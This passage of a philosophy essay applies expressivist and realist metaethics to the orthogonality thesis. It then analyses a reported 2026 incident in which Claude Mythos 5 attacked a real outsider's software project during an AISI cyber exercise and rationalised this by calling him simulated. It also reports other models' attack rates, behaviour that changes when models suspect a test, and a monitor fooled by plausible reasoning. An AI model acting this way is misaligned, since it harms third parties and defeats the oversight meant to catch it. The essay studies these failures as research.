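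Expressivists can even agree that wrongness causes moral judgments. Simpson discusses an argument for this by Christine Tiefensee. If the pain an act causes makes it wrong and also leads people to condemn it, then in a sense the act's wrongness leads them to condemn it. But pain has this effect only on those with a suitable sensibility. When the boys torment the cat, its pain leads the woman watching to condemn them but makes the boys laugh. The critics' argument requires moral facts to affect every sufficiently intelligent mind in the same way, whatever its sensibility.

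### Street's dilemma

If moral facts do not shape our attitudes, it is puzzling that our attitudes match them as well as we think they do. Street first used this puzzle against realists in 2006, in an argument about evolution. People tend to think they should look after their children and return favours. Ancestors who felt this way probably left more descendants, and this explanation does not involve moral truth. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if natural selection had led us to an independent moral truth, since we might have come to value so many other things. Her targets include realists like Enoch, who think moral facts play no part in causal explanations.

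Street extended the argument to quasi-realists in 2011. If they really mean that moral truth is independent of our attitudes, they face the same coincidence. If they don't, they should admit that it depends on our attitudes, as Street believes.

A quasi-realist can answer by relying on her own moral judgments, such as that suffering matters. Evolution led people to care about suffering, at least in those close to them, so she can conclude that to that extent it led them to the truth. The obvious objection is that anyone could defend any values this way. Charles Darwin suggested that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. By the same reasoning, such a woman could say that evolution had led her to see her duty.

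Gibbard distinguishes vast from tempered realists in "How Much Realism?" (2011) to answer this. Only vast realists need to give Street a scientific account of why we would tend to detect moral facts, and Gibbard agrees with her that their kind of realism fails. The tempered realists he wants to imitate don't claim to have such an account.

Some realists also do without one. According to Golub, Enoch thinks that evolution pushed people towards values such as reciprocity, and that these happened to fit the moral facts. According to a realist reply to Street in *Moral Lottery* (2011), we must consider ourselves lucky, but it is not irresponsible to keep our moral beliefs once we realise this. On this view, we should decide what to believe by working out which of all the claims we find plausible fit together best.

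*Darwinian Normative Skepticism* criticises the reply that natural selection happened to produce reliable moral dispositions but did not favour them for being reliable. A bookseller who keeps only books thin enough for a narrow shelf may end up with a shelf full of poetry without choosing any book for being poetry. Similarly, natural selection might have left us with good values without selecting them for being good.

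In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) doubts that Street's argument can establish her view. He grants that evolution has deeply influenced our moral judgments, but argues that for the most part this shows nothing about what ultimately makes moral claims true. That seems right, since explaining how people acquired their opinions about a subject does not usually settle what the subject is.

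For the orthogonality thesis, what each of these replies implies about a mind with a different history from ours matters more than which one succeeds. An example of such a mind would be a machine whose training gave it a final goal of making paperclips.

| Why our moral judgments are mostly true | What this implies about the machine |
|---|---|
| Moral truth depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging (Street) | Its judgments could be true for it, even if they favour paperclips |
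| Evolution happened to give us good values (Enoch) | Its judgments are true only if its training happened to do the same |
| We can explain it only by relying on our own moral judgments (Gibbard) | We can call it mistaken, but it can defend its own values in the same way |
| We detect moral facts, and science can explain how (vast realism) | It might detect them too, if intelligence is enough to detect them |

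Only vast realism gives any reason to expect greater intelligence to improve the machine's values, and Street and Gibbard both reject it. A defender of vast realism would also have to show that a machine could detect moral facts through intelligence alone, without something else that people have, such as sympathy. A machine that learned from human writing would share part of our history and might share some of our values, but that would be because of its training rather than its intelligence.

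### When realists copy quasi-realists

Realists can also move closer to expressivism. Reductive realists think we could also describe moral properties in non-moral words. On the simplest version that Streumer considers, "wrong" refers to whatever the speaker disapproves of. This sounds like the simple relativism on which Fred and Susan could both be right about lying.

Streumer argues that reductive realists can avoid this result if they take the "user" to be whoever is assessing a judgment rather than whoever made it. When Fred assesses the two judgments, his disapproval of lying makes his judgment true and Susan's false. The reverse is true when Susan assesses them. Like a quasi-realist, neither finds both judgments true. Reductive realists can also make sense of claims about moral error, and about acts that would be wrong whatever we thought of them, by linking these claims to the same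 attitudes that quasi-realists think they express.

He then imagines two communities that are exactly alike, except that quasi-realists are right about one and these reductive realists are right about the other. People in both have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and make the same moral inferences. The communities might still differ in motivation. In the quasi-realist community, someone who thinks lying is wrong disapproves of lying. In the other, she believes that she disapproves of it, which seems less closely connected to what she does. But Streumer argues that quasi-realists must allow that people are not always moved by their moral judgments, so this difference would probably be too small to detect. He suggests that it may have no philosophical importance, and that we could leave it to linguists.

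A machine might show a difference that these communities do not, but the difference would not help the critics. If the reductive realists were right, a machine that mistakenly believed it disapproved of killing could judge, on that basis, that killing is wrong. As it became more intelligent, it would probably discover its mistake. It would then have a reason to give up the judgment, but no new reason to disapprove of killing.

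Other reductive realists think that "wrong" refers to whatever property of things causes people to call them "wrong". If so, a machine that learned the word from people could know exactly which acts are wrong and still not care, much as it could know which acts are illegal and not care. Machines that had always used the word for whatever reduces the number of paperclips would be saying something true when they called a ban on steel "wrong". Learning which acts are wrong would not give a machine better goals on either version of reductive realism.

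Streumer's conclusion does not extend to robust realists, who think that moral properties are different from any we could describe in non-moral words. They will say that both of his communities lack a correct answer about lying that does not depend on anyone's point of view, including a machine's. In each community, Fred's judgment is true when Fred assesses it, and Susan's is true when Susan does. Quasi-realists would not put it that way, because each of them simply thinks that people who disagree with her are mistaken. Robust realists differ from them in claiming that there is a correct answer independent of every point of view, but those who reject the orthogonality thesis still have to show that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that answer and care about it.

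### Realism in name only

Some moral anti-realists think a realism based only on minimalism about truth is not worth arguing about. In their view, accepting it would change how people speak, and perhaps what they call themselves, but not how they act.

This seems right about the orthogonality thesis. Suppose engineers are about to switch on a powerful machine and want to know whether it will spare them. A philosopher tells them that moral judgments are beliefs after all, but means only that people can sensibly put "it is true that" in front of those judgments. The engineers learn nothing from this about what the machine will do, and learning that Blackburn is really a realist wouldn't help them either.

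The dismissal is less convincing when applied to people. Someone who thinks expressivists must treat all goals as equally good might object to cruelty more confidently after learning that expressivists don't have to. A quasi-realist who says that a superintelligence will know the moral truth may also mislead her listeners. They may trust the machine because they imagine it detects moral facts as reliably as it detects planets.

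Other kinds of realism would have larger consequences. Perhaps everyone who thought about ethics for long enough, with all the information and help they wanted, would agree in detail about what is good for people and how to weigh one person's good against another's. If so, anyone who wanted to do good would have a strong reason to care about the conclusions they would reach. An expressivist could accept this prediction of agreement as a claim about how people's attitudes would develop. It would count against the orthogonality thesis only if it also held for machines that began with no interest in anyone's good.

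## Does an AI that calls an act wrong and does it anyway make a moral judgment?

In July 2026 a real AI model showed a milder mismatch between words and conduct than the imaginary machine that wrote a perfect ethics paper while planning to kill its readers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet and switched off its safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures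 in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Then they either let the model carry on, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about what it was doing.

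After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 clarifications, it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25.

Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where the models themselves said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their conduct.

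### Calling an act harmful and calling it wrong

Saying that an attack would harm someone is different from saying that it is wrong. For an expressivist, the first states a fact, which a person can accept without disapproving of anything. Saying that the attack is outside the exercise describes the rules, and a card player can know that marking the cards is against the rules while he marks them. So the simplest description of these runs is that Mythos 5 could state the relevant facts and went ahead anyway, which a Humean would not find puzzling.

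Some of its answers came closer to moral judgment. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often wrote that a properly designed exercise would never depend on attacking an outsider. In one answer it wrote that this would be "both unreliable and unethical for the designers", and concluded that the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes that the designers intended the attack. The model could have used the same moral premise to conclude that it should leave the maintainer alone.

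The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes took dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, though it was 2026. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish their tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Mythos 5's training to confirm this.

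These excuses may not be evidence of a conscience. A person who did not mind hurting strangers would have no need to persuade himself that they were not real, but a language model may have learned to produce such excuses from human writing, whether or not it has any aversion to hurting people. Models also often attacked without an excuse. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

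### Four possible verdicts

Suppose a model says outright that attacking the project would be wrong, and then attacks it. The most dismissive expressivist verdict is that the model has made no moral judgment. On this view, it has learned which acts people condemn and produces the sentences they would use, much as the amoralist professor does when she calls embezzlement wrong.

A second verdict is that the model disapproves of the attack but wants something else more. This is harder to rule out than it looks, because a model that cares about people, but less than about its task, can act exactly like one that does not care about them at all. Suppose a model values finishing its task at 10 and avoiding harm to a real person at 2. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that the maintainer is real, the risk of harm counts for 0.4. If it is certain the maintainer is real, the harm counts for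 2. The task is worth more in both cases, so the model attacks every time.

To reveal the weak aversion, an experimenter would have to make the harmless option more attractive. If there were a harmless way of doing the task that was only slightly less satisfactory, with a value of 9, the model would lose only 1 by sparing the maintainer. A weakly averse model would then spare the maintainer if it thought the maintainer was more likely than not to be real, while an indifferent model would still attack. Mythos 5's constant rate of attack is therefore compatible with a weak aversion, but it isn't evidence of one.

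It is also possible that one attitude governs what the model says and another governs what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. People can be divided in this way too. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, Gibbard discusses the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which many people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. Gibbard thinks they accepted norms against hurting the stranger but were "in the grip" of norms about cooperating and doing what one is asked. A model with a strong tendency to finish its tasks might be in a similar condition.

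However, Milgram's subjects gave other signs that they objected to what they were doing. Many sweated, trembled and protested, and fewer obeyed when the victim was in the same room. Mythos 5 attacked just as often regardless of how much it learned about the maintainer.

Gibbard's account also limits how divided a mind can be, because accepting a norm includes a tendency to be governed by it. If the state behind a model's moral talk affected only its talk, it would not be acceptance of a norm, and the first verdict would apply. To accept the norm, the model must also follow it in some of its conduct. It might, for instance, refuse a direct request to attack a stranger's project, and stop following the norm only after hours of work on a hard problem.

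The last verdict relies on a view called communal internalism. Ordinary internalists think a person's moral judgments are necessarily connected to that person's own motives. Communal internalists think the necessary connection is to the motives of a community. On their view, nobody could make moral judgments unless such judgments generally moved people, but in a community where they do, an individual can make one without being moved. Similarly, a banknote has value only because people generally accept banknotes, but it keeps that value while forgotten in a drawer. A model that learned the word "wrong" from people might therefore judge an attack wrong without being moved at all.

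An expressivist should readily accept that the sentence "attacking the project is wrong" means the same in English whoever produces it, including a machine, because its meaning comes from how people use it. But a sentence can keep its meaning when nobody is using it to make a judgment, as when an actor calls another character a murderer. Communal internalists make the further claim that the unmoved model really judges the attack wrong. An expressivist who agrees must give up the idea that every individual moral judgment consists in an attitude of whoever makes it. She would also have to give up the guarantee that anyone with moral knowledge has a motive, because it depended on that idea.

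### Looking for an attitude in what a model does

The four verdicts lead us to expect different conduct.

| Verdict | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|
| No moral judgment | Moral argument changes what the model says, but does not change its conduct in the way the argument recommends |
| A weak attitude, outweighed | The model avoids the act when avoiding it costs little, and does it when the incentive is large |
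| Different attitudes govern speech and conduct | The model follows its stated view in some settings, such as short conversations, and ignores it in others |
| Meaning borrowed from a community | The model uses moral words competently and accepts correction about them, whether or not they affect what it does |

The last of these predictions overlaps with the first, because both allow a model to talk well about morality without caring about it, so experiments may be unable to tell them apart. The disagreement is over whether to call what the model does "judging", which doesn't affect what anyone should expect from the model.

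Järviniemi and colleagues provide some evidence about how models behave across settings. They built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each of eight models tried to complete an attack on an outsider. When a model did not go through with the attack, they classified the reasons that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to complete an attack | Main reason when it did not |
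|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

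GPT-5.5 has a perfect record here, but mostly because it met obstacles or expected to, which does not show that it had any moral objection to attacking. Opus 5 looks much better, since it usually held back after reasoning that an attack was harmful or outside the exercise. But the researchers counted those two reasons together, so Opus 5 could have been obeying the rules of the exercise rather than acting out of concern for the maintainer. The researchers also relied on the models' own reasoning, which may not reveal what led to the models' choices.

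The newer Anthropic models were also far more likely than Mythos 5 to consider that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had better values or had only noticed the test. GPT-6 Astra is difficult to interpret for another reason, which is that in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may not have thought there was anyone to hurt.

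An attitude towards hurting people should affect conduct whether or not anyone is watching. A driver who slows down only near speed cameras objects to fines rather than to speeding. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures from audits in which Anthropic used tools to examine its models' internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, good conduct in an audit is weak evidence of a general aversion to harm.

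The added clarifications roughly tested whether Mythos 5 would respond to argument. If it had cared much about the maintainer, strong evidence that the maintainer was real should have been enough to stop it. But it usually didn't stop unless its summary also told it not to attack, in which case it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. That looks more like following instructions than disapproving of hurting people, though weak disapproval might have helped the instruction work.

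The evidence on Mythos 5 in this one kind of task best fits the first verdict. The second remains possible because the researchers did not offer Mythos 5 an equally good way to finish the task without hurting anyone. The third depends largely on its conduct outside cybersecurity, which they did not study. If Mythos 5 reliably avoids harming people in most of its other work, it would be more accurate to call it divided than indifferent.

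### Does an attitude have to be a feeling?

Someone might object that these experiments are irrelevant because a machine has no feelings and so could not disapprove of anything. Lu makes a related objection to expressivism itself. Lu imagines future systems that work out moral principles for themselves, intend to follow them, and revise them when they find an inconsistency. Lu argues that such a system need not have emotions or desires. If moral judgments express emotions or desires, it is hard to see what this system's judgments could express.

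Lu thinks the objection applies to standard cognitivist theories as well as to expressivism, since the system might not have beliefs in the human sense either. Lu does not defend the moral judgments of current language models. Lu thinks these models predict plausible moral sentences and cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow.

Functionalists have a good reply. They classify a mental state by its role, meaning what produces it, what it leads to and how it interacts with other states. Similarly, a mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whether it uses a spring or glue. On this view, a state might count as disapproval of an attack, whether or not the agent feels anything, if it tends to make the agent avoid attacking, look for other ways to get what it wants, discourage others from attacking, and try to repair the damage if it has already attacked.

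Lu cannot easily reject this, because Lu's own conditions for having an ethics are functional. They require certain capacities and leave open whether the system is conscious. Lu also describes a moral intention as a plan-like state that commits an agent to act for a moral reason, and says that an agent can have one without feeling much motivation, as when someone intends to keep a promise only out of duty. Gibbard thinks that a judgment about what one ought to do expresses a state close to this one. A machine that met Lu's conditions would therefore have very nearly the state that Gibbard's theory requires, so it would not be a counterexample to the theory.

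Judging an act wrong may be harder for such a machine than judging that it ought not to do the act. Gibbard holds that thinking an act wrong involves accepting norms for guilt and resentment, and a machine that could not feel guilty would have no guilt of its own for the norms to govern. A functionalist might say that guilt too is a role, which includes admitting a fault, making amends and being less likely to repeat it. Gibbard could also appeal to plans for other people's situations. If I can plan what to do in Caesar's position, perhaps a machine can plan what to feel in mine. That seems more strained, since the machine would be planning for feelings it could never have.

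Under functionalism, using moral words is not enough to make a moral judgment. A program that printed "that is wrong" whenever someone mentioned theft would play almost none of the role of disapproval. Lu proposes that we credit a system with its own ethics only when doing so best explains what it does, and compares two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers explained its success by its enormous search and the rules its designers had given it. When AlphaGo beat leading Go players, professionals studied its new strategies, and people began to say that it understood the game. By this standard, Mythos 5's moral remarks during the July test give little reason to credit it with its own ethics, because they do not help explain what it did.

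What a machine needs before we accept its words as moral judgments also depends on our metaethics. Lu reports that Klincewicz and Frank suggest a machine's moral advice is easiest to accept as moral judgment if we combine cognitivism, externalism and the denial that there are moral facts. The machine would then not have to detect moral facts, since there would be none, or be moved by its own advice. But for an expressivist who ties each judgment to the attitudes of whoever makes it, the machine would need states that guide its conduct, however well it wrote about ethics.

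### From moral talk to goals

According to expressivism, anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has an attitude against it. To find out whether a model's moral statement is sincere, we therefore have to find out whether the model has that attitude, and the best evidence for that is how it behaves. This makes moral talk a less useful guide to a model's goals than it initially seems, because we cannot first establish that the model has made a moral judgment and then use this to predict its conduct.

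People rarely have to check each other in this way. When a new neighbour says that cruelty to animals is wrong, we assume she will not torment our cat, because we know from long experience that most people who say such things are at least somewhat averse to cruelty. With a language model, researchers have to find out how closely its conduct matches its moral statements, and the answer may differ between models and between tasks. Where they have found a close match, the statements are useful evidence of how the model will act. In the replays of the July test, the match was poor for most of the models.

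Even a sincere moral judgment is only a partial guide to what an agent will do. An agent that truly disapproves of hurting people may want other things more, and it need not have preventing harm as a final goal. Someone can likewise refuse to lie without making it her goal to reduce lying in the world. Lu suggests that a superintelligence could avoid such conflicts by building its moral views into a single measure of value that governed all its choices, so that no other aim could override them. Its moral claims, if honest, would then be a very good guide to its conduct, but the design would work equally well for a system that thought it right to turn people into paperclips.

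Moral talk can also make a dangerous model harder to catch. Anthropic analysed some earlier incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets during another cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic says the model had been told in these cases that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it had more excuse for its mistake than in the AISI test. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that an automated monitor reviewing the model's activity afterwards would probably have missed the misconduct in one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.
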